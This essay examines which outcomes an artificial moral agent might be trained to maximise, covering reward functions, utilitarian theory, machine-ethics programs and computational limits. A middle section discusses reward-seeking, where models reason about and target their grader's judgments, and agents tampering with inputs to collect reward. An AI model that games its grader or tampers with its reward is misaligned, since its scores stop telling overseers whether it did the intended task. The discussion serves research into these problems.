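# Which outcomes an artificial moral agent should be trained to maximise

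## What it means to give a machine a moral objective based on outcomes

Consequentialism is the family of moral theories on which the rightness of an act depends only on outcomes. The best known is utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by everyone's total well-being and counts each person's well-being equally. Engineers who build learning systems do something that looks similar when they choose a number and use a training procedure to adjust the system until its behaviour makes that number large or small. This resemblance has led philosophers and computer scientists to propose outcome-based objectives for artificial moral agents, meaning machines whose actions people can judge morally good or bad. (Whether such a machine must also be responsible or conscious is disputed.) Anyone writing such an objective has to decide which outcomes to include in the number and how to count them, and moral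 philosophers disagree about both.

### Outcomes as the standard of right action

The classic utilitarians, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, held that an act is right if and only if it produces a greater balance of pleasure over pain, summed over everyone, than any other act open to the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* breaks this view into eleven claims, among them that rightness depends only on consequences, that pleasure and pain are all that matters in the consequences, that everyone's pleasure and pain count, that the total matters rather than the average, and that rightness depends on actual rather than foreseeable consequences. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so a theorist can keep some and drop others. A theory needs only the first of these claims to be consequentialist. Even a theory nobody would want to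 defend, such as one on which an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas, meets that condition.

Deontologists think that some acts, such as breaking a promise, are wrong in themselves. A consequentialist thinks a past promise matters only because of what breaking it would now cause, such as distress to the person who relied on it.

A common objection to consequentialism is that nobody could calculate the effects of every act on every person for all time. Consequentialists usually answer by distinguishing a criterion of rightness, which is the condition an act must meet to be right, from a decision procedure, which is the method an agent uses to decide what to do. Bentham did not expect people to run his calculus of pleasures and pains before every moral judgment, and Sidgwick thought that the end that supplies the criterion need not be the one we consciously aim at. Similarly,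 the laws of physics govern the flight of a golf ball, but the golfer does not solve equations before the shot. According to *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, nobody seems ever to have defended utilitarianism as both the criterion and the everyday procedure.

Critics reply that a moral theory is pointless if people should not use it. David Cummiskey's "Consequentialism" (2020), in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics, illustrates this objection with an imaginary gas that turns everyone who breathes it into a sincere deontologist, someone who believes in duties for their own sake. If deontologists would do more good, consequentialists ought to release the gas, even though it would abolish their own belief. Cummiskey accepts this implication but denies that it refutes consequentialism, since a theory may be true even when it is not good to accept it. Similarly,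 a designer of machines may believe that only outcomes matter and still build a machine that follows fixed rules and never calculates outcomes.

### Reward, policy and expected return

Reinforcement learning is a class of methods for teaching a system to make a sequence of decisions. In the standard model, as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, an agent is at each step *t* in some state *s*. Its policy, written π, is the rule that takes it from states to actions. The action *a* changes the state, and a reward function *R* assigns a number to what happened. The sum of these numbers over a whole run is the return. The agent's goal is a policy with the highest expected return:

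$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; \pi\right]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over every course events might take under the policy, weighted by probability. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example, with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. Discounting is harmless when the aim is to get a robot to a door quickly. If the rewards stand for feelings, however, it makes a pain tomorrow matter less than an equal pain today, and a utilitarian would want a justification for this. When the number of steps is known in advance, the designer can avoid the problem by setting γ to 1.

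Control engineers write the same problem with a cost function, which is a reward with the sign reversed, so training minimises it. A cost function often has several terms. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (Naser, 2025) describes a diagnostic classifier whose cost function is its ordinary prediction error plus a penalty, multiplied by a weight λ, whenever it gives high probability to two diagnoses that the designer has declared incompatible. The weight determines how much accuracy can be traded for consistency. If the penalty were for harm to a patient instead of inconsistency, choosing λ would be a moral judgment.

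The distinction between criterion and procedure also applies here. The formula ranks policies, as a criterion of rightness ranks acts, but it doesn't settle how the system chooses an action in a new case. Some systems use a model of their environment to compare the expected results of their options before each action. Others have learned a policy that maps states directly to actions, without forecasting results. Training on the same objective can produce either kind, and whether either is thereby a utilitarian is a further question.

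A reward does not have to depend on outcomes. The reward function *R* takes the action as an input, so a designer can deduct ten points for every lie, whatever the lie brings about. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives the limiting case, in which the agent receives +1 whenever it does what a fixed policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. Maximising this reward reproduces the policy, whichever policy the designer chose, so a strict rule-follower can be a reward maximiser. A page on consequentialism at the Alignment Forum, an online venue for AI alignment research, adds that, conversely, an agent can evaluate actions by their consequences without having a utility function. In the sense that matters for the moral theory, a consequentialist objective is narrower than a reward, because it scores only outcomes, whatever actions led to them.

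Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, 2022) works out the conditions on goals under which this is true. Four of them come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved in 1944 that numbers can represent a set of preferences among gambles exactly when the preferences are complete (any two gambles can be compared), transitive, continuous and independent. A fifth condition, specific to sequences of decisions, concerns time.

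Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that completeness, the requirement that any two outcomes can be ranked, is already a strong demand. Some philosophers think that happiness and justice have no common measure. A designer who agrees cannot express that view in a reward function, because the function ranks every pair of outcomes whether or not a ranking makes sense. Summing scores over time can also leave out something a person values. A patient may care that the day got better, as well as how each half of it felt, but adding a morning score to an evening score misses the improvement unless the evening's score also depends on the morning.

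### How the idea entered machine ethics

Machine ethics studies how autonomous systems can behave ethically. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) dates the field's rapid growth from a 2006 workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Utilitarianism was among the first theories that researchers tried to program. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen implemented a hedonistic version, which counts only pleasure and pain. *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics* (Della Foresta, 2020) takes their work as evidence that consequentialism is by nature algorithmic.

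Della Foresta's main argument is that a machine needs a verdict in every case. If two equally weighty rules conflict and a machine has no way of ranking them, it may stop or carry on as if there were no conflict. Della Foresta claims that consequentialism always gives a verdict because it has a single standard, but I doubt that the argument shows this.

A single complete ranking of outcomes guarantees a right answer to every dilemma, but a consequentialist need not have such a ranking. Some hold that certain values are incomparable and accept that some dilemmas have no right answer. Della Foresta's own example, in which networked cars sacrifice one passenger to save five, scores each manoeuvre by the number of people affected and the number harmed, but provides no way to weigh these scores against each other when they favour different manoeuvres.

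By January 2024 the field had produced enough work on reinforcement learning for a systematic review by Vishwanath and colleagues, who narrowed 605 search results to a few dozen papers. The most common technique was changing the reward function, which 22 papers did, while 8 changed the policy. The review classes about a dozen papers as consequentialist, about as many as deontological, and 13 as based on the values of human experts. The consequentialist count is less reliable because the reviewers included any paper that did not explicitly encode rules or norms, so many of the designers may never have chosen a theory of value.

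### Five choices in every objective

Such a choice is easy to make without noticing, as an example from Hibbard (2015) shows. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues for instructing machines through numerical values for outcomes instead of rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. In the example, a police robot sees a hitman aiming at a victim. Each man may end up dead, wounded or unharmed, which makes nine outcomes, and Hibbard gives each a value between 0 (both dead) and 1 (both unharmed). The robot multiplies each outcome's value by its probability and adds the results. The total is 0.764 if it shoots at the hitman and 0.36 if it does not, so it shoots.

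In Hibbard's table, an unharmed victim is worth 0.8 more than a dead one, and an unharmed hitman only 0.2 more. If the two men counted equally, at 0.5 for unharmed, 0.25 for wounded and 0 for dead, Hibbard's probabilities would give expected values of about 0.55 for shooting and 0.60 for holding fire, so the robot would not shoot. Many people will prefer that it shoot, on the ground that the hitman has made himself liable to be shot. But that is a moral view about whose outcomes count and how much, and the designer built it into the table by choosing the values.

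Anyone who writes an outcome-based objective makes five choices, knowingly or not. One is the target, the kind of outcome the designer wants more or less of, such as pleasure, pain, satisfied preferences, well-being more broadly defined, or the risk of harm. The classic utilitarians chose pleasure and pain. Others add knowledge, friendship or freedom as goods in their own right.

To train a machine to reduce pain, a designer needs a numerical measure as well as the judgement that pain is bad. This might be a patient's rating from 0 to 10 or the number of requests for painkillers. These measures will sometimes give different results, and neither is the same as the pain itself. Naser cites recommender systems as a warning. Their designers optimised engagement, which is easy to record, and the resulting products encourage addictive use. The designer of a moral agent must also decide when to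 measure the outcome and whether later measurements count for less. The discount factor sets how much they count.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* distinguishes the question of whose outcomes count from the question of what makes an outcome good. Utilitarians consider all people, wherever and whenever they live, as well as animals. A hospital might instead want an assistant that considers only its patients, or only its patients and their nurses.

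An objective that considers more than one individual needs an aggregation rule, which combines the good and harm done to each of them into one ranking of outcomes. The utilitarian rule is to add them up. A designer could instead take the average, or give extra weight to whoever is worst off. The sum and the average always produce the same ranking when the group of people is fixed, but they can differ when an action changes how many people there are.

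The remaining choice is whether to judge an action by its actual or expected outcome. *Types of Utilitarianism* describes a doctor who treats a patient's chronic runny nose with a drug that cures one patient in a hundred and kills the rest. This patient is cured. The doctor acted rightly if the actual outcome is what counts, but recklessly if the expected outcome is. Reinforcement learning optimises for the expected outcome. A single lucky run earns a high reward, but over many runs the deaths outweigh the cures, and training steers the policy away from the drug.

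Maximising expected value implies a particular attitude to risk. It ranks a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives above a 50% chance of saving 150, because 100 expected lives are more than 75, even though the first option will most likely save nobody. A designer can make a catastrophe weigh heavily by giving it a very low value. But an expected sum cannot express a concern with risk that violates the independence condition, as Abel and colleagues note, and many people's choices among gambles violate that condition.

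### Three plans for two patients

In this invented case, an assistant must choose one of three plans for two patients, Ana and Ben. Under each plan, both patients have one feeling in the morning and another in the evening. The figures give the valence of each feeling, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant it is, with zero as neutral.

| Plan | Ana, morning | Ana, evening | Ben, morning | Ben, evening | Ana's ranking | Ben's ranking |
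|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | −4 | −4 (1% chance of −104) | 1st | 3rd |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3rd | 2nd |
| C | −2 | 5 | −6 | 4 | 2nd | 1st |

Under Plan A, there is a 1% chance that Ben's evening scores 100 points lower than expected. All the other figures are certain.

The case assumes that a 4 for Ana and a 4 for Ben are equally pleasant. No real instrument guarantees this, and philosophers still argue over how to compare the strength of one person's pleasures or preferences with another's. The rankings contain less information than the feelings, because they show only the order in which each patient puts the plans, not how strongly the patient prefers one to another. We also can't infer the rankings from the feelings, since Ben's first choice is the plan that gives him his worst morning, and he may have reasons that aren't in the table.

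## Whether training on a cost function makes a consequentialist moral agent

Suppose a hospital trains an assistant to choose between the three plans for Ana and Ben, and it learns to choose well by its designers' standard. Someone who calls it a consequentialist moral agent could be making any of four claims:

- Its designers scored it on outcomes during training.
- It chooses by predicting the outcomes of its options.
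- It ranks those outcomes morally and impartially, counting everyone they affect.
- It is a moral agent, so people can properly call its actions right or wrong.

These claims need not all be true of the same agent. Hibbard's police robot predicts outcomes and picks the best one without any training, and its table of values favours the victim over the hitman.

### What the training score measures

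A cost function need not concern outcomes at all. Language models, which produce text, start their training by imitating documents. The model gives a probability to every word that might come next, and the cost depends on the probability it gave to the word that did:

$$\text{cost} = -\log p(\text{next word} \mid \text{text so far})$$

The cost is 0.69 if the model gives the actual next word a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gives it a probability of 0.9. Suppose the document is a nurse's note recording that Ben received morphine at noon. The model lowers its cost by giving "morphine" a high probability, and the cost is the same whether the drug relieved Ben's pain or stopped his breathing.

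Developers often follow this stage with reinforcement learning, which sounds closer to consequentialism. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes the traditional arrangement, in which the model answers a question and the reward measures how similar its answer is to a reference answer. Each question is a complete one-step problem, so nothing that happens after the answer can change the score. Researchers have also tried rewards that need no reference answer, such as agreement with the majority of the model's own answers, and random rewards. A model trained this way may give good medical advice, but its score does not depend on whether anyone took the advice or recovered.

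We have to define an outcome as what happens to those the act affects if we want to distinguish consequentialist objectives from other kinds. If a matching answer counted as an outcome in itself, so would a true statement, and a ban on lying would be a consequentialist objective.

A designer can write a reward that depends only on outcomes in this sense, for example by rewarding the assistant according to how Ana and Ben feel afterwards. The case for calling a learning system a consequentialist is strongest for agents trained on rewards like this.

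### The argument that reinforcement learners are utilitarians

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that a reinforcement learner is "akin to a hedonistic act utilitarian", someone who judges each act separately by the pleasure and pain it brings. She starts from the distinction in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook between reward, which measures how good the present step is, and the value of a state, which is a prediction of the rewards still to come. The agent chooses actions by value. On her account, utilitarians reason in the same way. They define the good in non-moral terms, classically pleasure and pain, to avoid a circular definition, and choose the act they expect to produce the most good.

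Roff also argues that in both cases the standard of success lies outside the agent's control, and the agent maximises over a period whose proper length is open to dispute. She likens a policy to utilitarianism used as a decision procedure, since each maps a situation to an act. She doubts that utilitarians can keep this procedure separate from the criterion of rightness. A utilitarian who follows rules will eventually meet a case where breaking the rule does more good, and must then either keep to the rule for its own sake or go back to judging single acts.

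She also argues that the two fail in similar ways. A learning agent that tampers with its own inputs to collect reward resembles a person who enters Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user the best possible feelings in place of a real life.

Della Foresta starts from the moral theory and compares it with artificial general intelligence. Consequentialism is teleological (it judges acts by their consequences), maximising and impartial, and any future artificial general intelligence would supposedly be similar. On this view, present machines are already teleological because every machine has a function. It is a plausible extrapolation that future ones would also be maximising and impartial.

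The argument doesn't establish that a machine with a function judges by consequences, since a toaster has a function but doesn't compare outcomes. Della Foresta also gives a counterexample to the claim about impartiality. In one version of the case of the networked cars, the manufacturer of the car with one passenger has built it to protect its own occupant whatever happens, because buyers prefer that. The car stays in its lane, and the five people in the other car lose their escape route. Della Foresta concludes that all such machines should share an impartial ethic. That may be right, but it is a recommendation to designers, and this car works exactly as intended without following it.

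### Whose good the reward represents

Roff acknowledges that utilitarianism is not egoism, yet a reinforcement learner maximises its own return. If reward corresponds to pleasure, the agent looks more like someone who pursues only her own pleasure than like a utilitarian. Roff points out that human utilitarians also begin with their own pleasure and pain, and need education and social feeling to extend their concern to others. The learning agent has a reward signal and an instruction to maximise it, but no social feeling to build on.

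A designer can close part of this gap by including other people's good in the reward. Suppose the hospital trains three copies of the assistant with the same algorithm and rewards each with a different sum of expected feelings from the table.

| Reward | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's feelings | 12 | 2 | 3 | A |
| Ben's feelings | −9 | 0 | −2 | B |
| Both patients' feelings | 3 | 2 | 1 | A |

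Only the copy in the last row treats the two patients impartially, and even its reward leaves out everyone else, including the nurses. Impartiality therefore depends on what the designer puts into the reward, and so does hedonism. Roff's description of the agent as hedonistic fits a reward that measures pleasure, but most rewards measure something else, such as a robot's distance from a door. The agent also need not feel anything when it receives a reward.

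### Whether the agent pursues its reward

Even an agent trained on an impartial reward may not care about what the reward measures. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner disputes the common assumption that a trained agent aims at the reward itself. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimiser would rather collect the reward without eating the pizza than eat the pizza without the reward. An agent can score highly throughout training without having this preference.

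The reason lies in how the algorithm uses the reward. REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms of the kind that Turner discusses, adjusts the parameters θ of the agent's network after each action:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here *G* is the return that followed the action, and α is a small number that sets the size of the step. The term after *G* is the direction in which to move the parameters to make action *a* more likely in state *s*. A high return therefore makes the actions that preceded it more likely. The reward sets the size of the change, but the formula does not require the network to represent reward. After training, engineers can delete the reward function and the policy will act as before.

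Training may also strengthen something other than what the designer intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes two well-known cases. Designers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right instead. A classifier meant to detect pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. Both systems behaved correctly on their training cases, so their scores did not reveal the problem.

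In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient training, such as REINFORCE, which adjusts a policy directly without using a model to forecast results. According to a later forum question, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer gwern argues that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The clearest case is a system that plans by forecasting the reward of each option and choosing the highest. But the type of algorithm may not settle whether reward is the target, because policy-gradient training could produce a network that has learned to plan internally.

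Recent language models make reward-seeking more than a theoretical possibility. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* defines a reward-seeker as a model that targets the judgments of its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, instead of the behaviour its designers intended. During training, several frontier models have reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward, without special prompting. This reasoning shows that a model can represent its grader, but not that it would give up the intended task for a better grade. Testing that requires experiments in which the intended behaviour differs from the behaviour that earns the best grade.

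Neither side of this dispute shows that training produces the utilitarian Roff describes. If Turner is right, the agent may have learned habits or goals that only happened to earn reward in training. If it is a reward-seeker, it aims at a grader's verdict rather than at how Ana and Ben feel. It could still have learned to care about the patients themselves, but a high training score is compatible with all three possibilities.

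In slides on reward in natural agents, de Font Reaulx (2026) describes a tension between two roles that theorists give reward. It should be a simple signal for updating behaviour, and it should also be what the agent is trying to achieve. Roff's comparison depends on one number filling both roles. She comes close to conceding that it may not, since she writes that the agent maximises "purely by trial and error", without reference to the overall goal.

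### When everything maximises something

Any policy maximises some reward, even if only a reward of +1 for doing what the policy prescribes. Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for finding less trivial rewards. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) explains that it starts with an optimal policy and looks for a reward function that would yield it. Applied to a nurse who keeps every promise whatever the consequences, it would return a reward that she maximises, even though she is not a consequentialist.

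The claim that an agent maximises reward is more informative if we limit the kinds of reward allowed. A Markov reward depends on the present situation, not on the history that led to it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* focuses on these rewards partly because they can represent the immediate worth of a state of affairs, and partly because rewards for whole histories become hard to learn as the histories get longer.

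Under this restriction, some aims have no matching reward. Suppose the assistant gives first Ana and then Ben one of two drugs, and all that matters is that both get the same one. Giving Ben the drug Ana got must then earn more reward than giving him the other. No reward can meet this condition if the state at Ben's turn does not record which drug Ana received.

But the designer can add Ana's drug to the description of the state. A detailed enough description can also include every promise and lie, in which case the restriction rules out very little. This weakens Roff's comparison. To tell whether an agent is a consequentialist, we need to know which quantity it maximises and whether it chooses by comparing outcomes.

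### Where moral terms apply in a reinforcement learner

Knoks and Slavkovik ask what it would take to call an agent's behaviour moral in the first place. They divide moral vocabulary into four main groups:

- deontic terms, such as right, wrong and required;
- evaluative terms, such as good, bad and better;
- terms of fittingness, such as justified and appropriate;
- reasons for and against an action.

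They begin with self-interest, taking literally the textbook picture in which the reward is the agent's own good. An action with a positive reward is then good for the agent, at least locally. An action is right if it belongs to the optimal policy, so an action that is bad for the agent now can still be right. A whole policy can also be good, right or fitting. A reward can be an amount of goodness, or perhaps a reason, but it cannot be right or wrong, because rewards come in degrees and rightness does not.

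In their view, morality has the same structure but is independent of self-interest, since what is best for an agent may be morally bad. They conclude that morality needs its own reward function. We can call a policy moral only once we have that function, and we mean that the policy is the best one according to it.

Knoks and Slavkovik test this on three proposals. In "Cake or Death", which Abel, MacGlashan and Littman published in 2016, an agent doesn't know whether the ethical act is to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. Baking earns 1 if baking is ethical, killing earns 3 if killing is ethical, and the agent can first ask a companion which it is. If each possibility is equally likely, a wrong act earns nothing and asking carries no penalty, then the expected reward is 0.5 for baking at once, 1.5 for killing at once and 2 for asking first. The agent asks, which the three researchers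 call sensible. Without the companion, on these assumptions, it would kill. Knoks and Slavkovik approve of the separate ethical reward but find the moral theory very odd, because in one of the two cases killing three people is the best thing to do.

The second proposal, by Noothigattu and colleagues (2019), trains one policy to maximise points in Pac-Man and another on demonstrations in which Pac-Man eats no ghosts. A third component decides which policy acts at each moment. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the rewards behind the second policy mix game points with the intended moral penalties, so nothing in the system counts as a moral standard. Their verdict is strict, since an observer could still judge the behaviour by a standard that the program does not contain.

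They prefer the work of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, who rank several values and give the agent a separate reward for each. The agent maximises the highest-ranked value first, then the next. An act can therefore be good in one respect and bad in another, but the ranking is the same in every situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a dinner appointment, yet in other circumstances a promise may matter more than someone's welfare.

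Under this analysis, behaviour is moral relative to a reward function that the designer has labelled moral. "Cake or Death" shows that this label guarantees little. A designer who wants a consequentialist moral agent also has to choose the right function, and the analysis leaves that choice to moral theory.

### What else a moral agent might need

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed an undemanding definition of moral agency in 2004. An agent is a system that acts on the environment it belongs to, and it is a moral agent if its actions "can cause moral good or evil". They look for three properties: the system responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can adapt. Whether a system has these properties depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features we choose to observe. Floridi's *Artificial agents and their moral nature* concludes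 that such an agent does not need free will, mental states or responsibility.

Under this definition, the ward assistant would probably be a moral agent, since its choice of plan can hurt Ben. An adaptive robot that follows fixed duties would probably qualify too, so the definition is easy to meet and has no special connection with consequentialism.

*Levels of Abstraction and Morality* criticises the use of all three properties. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses Floridi and Sanders's own levels of abstraction to show differences between people and computers, and asks whether designers could ever stop being responsible for a program because it rewrites itself. Knoks and Slavkovik treat the definition as a stipulation. They accept that it may cover simple animals, but reply that we have good reason to make machines less harmful whatever we call them.

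Others think moral agency requires consciousness. Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness and Ethics*, report Steve Torrance's view that an artificial agent without sentience is not a genuine subject of moral appraisal, because moral agency requires empathy and empathy requires feeling. They take this view seriously but focus on what consciousness does. In LIDA, their computer model of cognition, groups of processes compete for attention several times a second, and the system broadcasts the winner's contents to all its parts to prompt an action. They think this function plays a part in most moral decisions. A machine could perform it whether or not it feels anything, and they think many moral problems don't require empathy.

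In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) denies that moral agency requires consciousness, but sets a higher standard for it than Floridi and Sanders do. Semler distinguishes agents whose actions can be wrong from agents who are also responsible for them. Causing harm is not enough for moral agency, since a gust of wind that destroys a house does nothing wrong. Semler argues that existing language models and reinforcement learners are neither kind of agent because they have no mental states and therefore cannot act intentionally. Semler adds that they lack moral understanding and do not respond to moral reasons.

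That verdict dates from January 2025. Some models now reason in words about their graders, which gives people who argue that machines have mental states more evidence, but reasoning about a grade still falls some way short of responding to a moral reason.

The lack of reasons is easy to see when an agent has a single reward. The assistant that maximises both patients' feelings chooses Plan A because its total is 3. A doctor who made the same choice would recognise Ben's −9 as a reason against it, and might apologise to him. That reason can't be recovered from the total. Knoks and Slavkovik similarly object that agents trained on human feedback can offer no real justification for a decision beyond having maximised the reward.

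### Whether anyone can compute the best outcome

A consequentialist agent that chooses by comparing outcomes also has to finish the comparison in time. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) studies how the computation required grows with the size of the problem. In the easiest case, an imaginary oracle immediately gives the moral value of any option. The agent finds the best single action by asking the oracle about each one in turn, so twice as many actions take twice as long.

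Plans with several actions are harder to evaluate because the actions affect one another. Two drugs may each help a patient but be dangerous together, so the agent has to consider every combination. With *n* actions there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, which is 15 for four actions and more than a billion for 30. If order also matters, four actions give 64 plans and ten give nearly ten million. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, and both counts grow faster than any such power.

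Real agents must predict outcomes from uncertain evidence. A common tool is the Bayesian network, a diagram of which events make others more or less likely. Working out exact probabilities in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, and so is approximating them. This means that no fast general method exists for either if, as most computer scientists believe, P ≠ NP.

The problem gets worse when the agent sees only part of a changing world and must keep making decisions indefinitely. Finding the best policy is then undecidable, which means no algorithm can do it in every case, however long it runs. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

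These results describe the worst cases. A hospital with four possible treatments can check all 64 ordered plans, and networks with a simple structure, such as a single chain of causes, allow fast exact answers. Rules also often take less computation to apply. Stenseke cites a 2020 study by Lindner and colleagues in which checking a plan against duties took time proportional to its size, whereas the utilitarian check was intractable. But a rule-follower still has to recognise its situation, and somebody has to work out beforehand which rules are good.

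None of this refutes consequentialism as a criterion of rightness. Stenseke suggests that the theory may work better as an ideal than as a way of making decisions. Training does much of the computation before the agent has to act, but in hard environments there is no general guarantee of how close the resulting policy is to the best one.

Della Foresta replies that a machine needs only to do as well as a person, and can use shortcuts as people do. It could favour its immediate surroundings and heavily discount distant consequences. This makes the calculation manageable, but it gives up some of the impartiality that was supposed to make consequentialism attractive. An assistant built this way would give less weight to a patient in another ward, or to Ben a year from now, because the calculation would take too long if it fully included them.

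## Pleasure and pain as the target

An obvious target for a consequentialist objective is how people feel. Hedonism, the theory behind this choice, holds that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. Hedonists use both words broadly. Pleasure includes enjoying a meal, solving a problem or helping a friend, and pain includes grief and boredom as well as a burnt hand. Hedonists value health, money and justice only for the feelings they lead to.

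Designers may like hedonism because it gives them one kind of thing to measure, so they can put a broken leg and a cancelled visit on the same scale.

### Bentham's calculation

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham says that the value of a pleasure or pain to the person who feels it depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. To judge an act, he also considers fecundity, the chance that more feelings of the same kind will follow; purity, the chance that feelings of the opposite kind will not follow; and extent, the number of people the act affects.

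The calculation starts with one person. We list the pleasures and pains the act produces at first, then the later ones, and give each a value. We subtract the pains from the pleasures to get the act's balance for that person. We then do the same for everyone else whose interests the act affects, and add up the balances.

Fecundity and purity don't need separate entries in this sum because it already includes the later feelings. Plan C gives Ben a painful morning (−6) and a pleasant evening (4). A designer who scored the evening, and also treated the morning's pain as less bad because a pleasure follows it, would count the evening twice.

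Giving a feeling more weight because it is nearer in time means discounting later feelings, which a hedonist has good reason to avoid. If a distant pain is less likely to happen than a near one, the calculation already allows for that by weighing each pain's certainty.

Bentham gives no formula for combining the dimensions of a single feeling. A simple one multiplies them:

$$\text{net pleasure of an act} = \sum_{i} I_i \times D_i \times p_i$$

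Here *I* is the intensity of person *i*'s feeling (negative if it is unpleasant), *D* is how long it lasts and *p* is its probability. The formula gives an hour at intensity 4 the same value as four hours at intensity 1, which is a substantial assumption about how feelings combine over time.

### A program that adds up pleasure

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes JEREMY, a program that performs a simplified version of this calculation. The user enters an action and the name of a person it affects, then estimates how much pleasure or displeasure that person will feel and how likely this is. The amount is one of five levels, from very pleasurable (2) to very displeasurable (−2). The likelihood is 0.8 (very likely), 0.5 (somewhat likely) or 0.2 (not very likely). Once the user has done this for every person and action, JEREMY multiplies each amount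 by its likelihood, adds up the results for each action and presents the action with the highest total. If several actions tie, it presents them all as equally right. JEREMY has no separate input for duration, so the user has to allow for it when choosing the amount.

Suppose a nurse uses JEREMY to choose a plan for Ana and Ben. She treats each patient's day as a single feeling and marks every feeling as very likely.

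| Plan | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very pleasurable, 1.6 | somewhat displeasurable, −0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | somewhat pleasurable, 0.8 | neither, 0 | 0.8 |
| C | somewhat pleasurable, 0.8 | somewhat displeasurable, −0.8 | 0 |

Plans A and B tie. If the nurse instead describes Ben's day under Plan A as very displeasurable, Plan A's total falls to 0 and Plan B scores higher. She also has no good way to enter Ben's 1% chance of a terrible evening. The lowest likelihood she can enter is twenty times too high, and the lowest amount is −2, whether his evening is a −4 or a −104.

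Finer scales would solve these problems, but Anderson and colleagues abandoned hedonistic act utilitarianism because they judged that it conflicts with the intuitions of expert ethicists, since it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. They think an ethical theory should agree with such intuitions and also be consistent, complete and practical.

They turned to W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, which are obligations that a stronger obligation can override. Two of these duties split the utilitarian principle into doing the most good and causing the least harm, and the duty not to harm is stronger. Their next program, MEDETHEX, learned from ethicists' verdicts how to resolve conflicts between duties when a patient refuses treatment. It needed only four of the 18 possible cases to learn a principle that covered the rest.

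Extra weight on pain applies equally to pain the agent causes and pain it fails to prevent, so an objective that scores only outcomes can include it. Such an objective cannot give priority to the duty not to harm, because that duty concerns harm the agent causes.

*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* defends hedonism against this change of direction. It argues that a sufficiently advanced care robot may eventually need only the duty to choose an option with good enough expected welfare. One objection is that moral values aren't numbers. If John arrives fifteen minutes late for George's wedding, he can't make up for it by giving George fifteen dollars.

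The reply is that a system based on duties needs numbers too. The Andersons later built a robot to remind an elderly woman to take her medicine, and it scores how far each action satisfies or violates each duty. While she can safely wait, a reminder scores −1 because it intrudes on her autonomy, and staying silent scores 2. Patients can also usually give a number, or at least a range, when a doctor asks them to rate their pain from 1 to 10.

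On this view, an option is good enough if it makes some people happier without making anyone unhappy. For Ana and Ben, only Plan B qualifies, because Plans A and C both give Ben more pain than pleasure. But in many hospital decisions no option qualifies, and another criterion is then needed to choose between the options.

### Feelings of the machine's own

All these calculations count the feelings of the people affected. In *AI safety engineering through introduction of self-reference into felicific calculus*, Majot and Yampolskiy suggest Bentham's calculation as a working ethical system for machines. They also propose giving the machine synthetic pleasure, pain and empathy to make the calculations easier.

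Synthetic pain could mean an internal number that rises when the assistant predicts that a patient will hurt, or it could mean pain that the assistant really feels. The number might help the assistant estimate Ben's feelings, but it would not change the moral total. If the assistant felt pain or pleasure, an impartial hedonist would have to count it alongside Ana's and Ben's. If the assistant got 3 units of pleasure from carrying out Plan C, for example, that plan's total would rise from 1 to 4 and beat Plan A's 3, although neither patient would feel any different.

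Edelman (2022), in *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI*, argues that it is dangerous to build a system that feels pain. A system that can have unpleasant experiences may suffer whenever it can't act to escape them. Edelman adopts Thomas Metzinger's definition of suffering as conscious states that we would not want to experience if we had any choice.

Engineers may still want to build systems that feel pain, because pain is hard to ignore. A gamer can ignore a display showing that her character's health is low, but not if the game connects that health to her own vital organs. Edelman also cites evolutionary simulations in which a mixture of good and bad states motivated agents better than good states alone. If the simulations are right, a system without the capacity for pain might learn less well.

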